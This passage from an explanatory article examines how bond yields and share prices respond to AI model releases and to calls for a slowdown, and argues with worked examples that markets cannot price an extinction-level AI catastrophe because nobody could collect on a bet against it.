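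Björkegren added many more open models to the sample, bringing it to 24 closed and 23 open ones. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points for closed models and rose by about as much for open ones. For all 47 together, the change was close to zero. Because the two groups use similar technology, the difference may reflect investors' views about who will profit from it. Other news around the release dates could also explain it.

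These studies do not predict how bonds would respond to a slowdown. If the pattern is real at all, a delay to a closed model might raise yields and a limit on open models might lower them. An effect of 0.1 points over six weeks would also be very hard to detect in a month like September 2026, when oil prices and the Federal Reserve were moving the bond market.

### Why share prices may leave out a catastrophe

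Even investors who take the danger seriously may have no way to profit from it. Normally, an investor who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. If the price has fallen by then, the investor keeps the difference. Such sales push the price down until it reflects the risk.

Suppose a share costs $100. There is a 90% chance that it rises to $105 and a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe. If markets survive the catastrophe, the share falls to $40.

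| Type of catastrophe | Short seller's result without it | Result if it happens | Average usable gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Markets survive | −$5 | +$60 | +$1.50 |
| Nobody survives | −$5 | Nothing usable | −$4.50 |

In the first case, the short sale is profitable on average, so investors who know the odds will push the price down. In the second case, short sellers lose money in every outcome they survive, so even an investor who fully believed in a 10% chance of extinction would have no financial reason to bet against the share. Options and insurance have the same problem, because nobody would be left to pay or collect.

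Diversification limits what investors lose from one company's data breach, but not from human extinction, which would destroy all their investments at once. The risk of extinction can make them less willing to save, but it gives them no reason to prefer bonds, cash or land to Nvidia shares, since those would become worthless too.

Fear of extinction should affect prices through this reluctance to save. A bond that pays $5 a year forever is worth $125 if investors require a return of 4% a year. If they start to believe there is a 1% chance each year that nobody will be left to receive the payments, they will require about 5%, and the bond will be worth about $100. Shares and property would fall for the same reason. A slowdown that people trusted to remove the danger would raise the prices of most long-lived assets. Investors who see the danger before others do can profit only if the others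 become afraid while markets still work.

Fear can therefore move share prices even though investors cannot hedge against extinction. Someone who sold chip shares short on the Friday before Amodei's essay and bought them back on Monday made a profit they could spend. Such traders need to guess how other traders will react, but they don't need to know whether the danger is real.

Investors can price smaller catastrophes more easily. The botnet that Amodei described would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage but leave markets working. Even so, the developer's share price would reflect only the damage it had to pay for. Suppose racing ahead adds $10 billion to a developer's value but carries a 5% chance of causing $400 billion in damage to other listed companies, or $20 billion on average. If nobody can make the developer pay, slowing down lowers its value by $10 billion and raises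 the other companies' combined value by $20 billion. An investor who owned all the companies would gain $10 billion. A fall in AI shares after a slowdown call is therefore weak evidence that the slowdown would make investors as a whole poorer.
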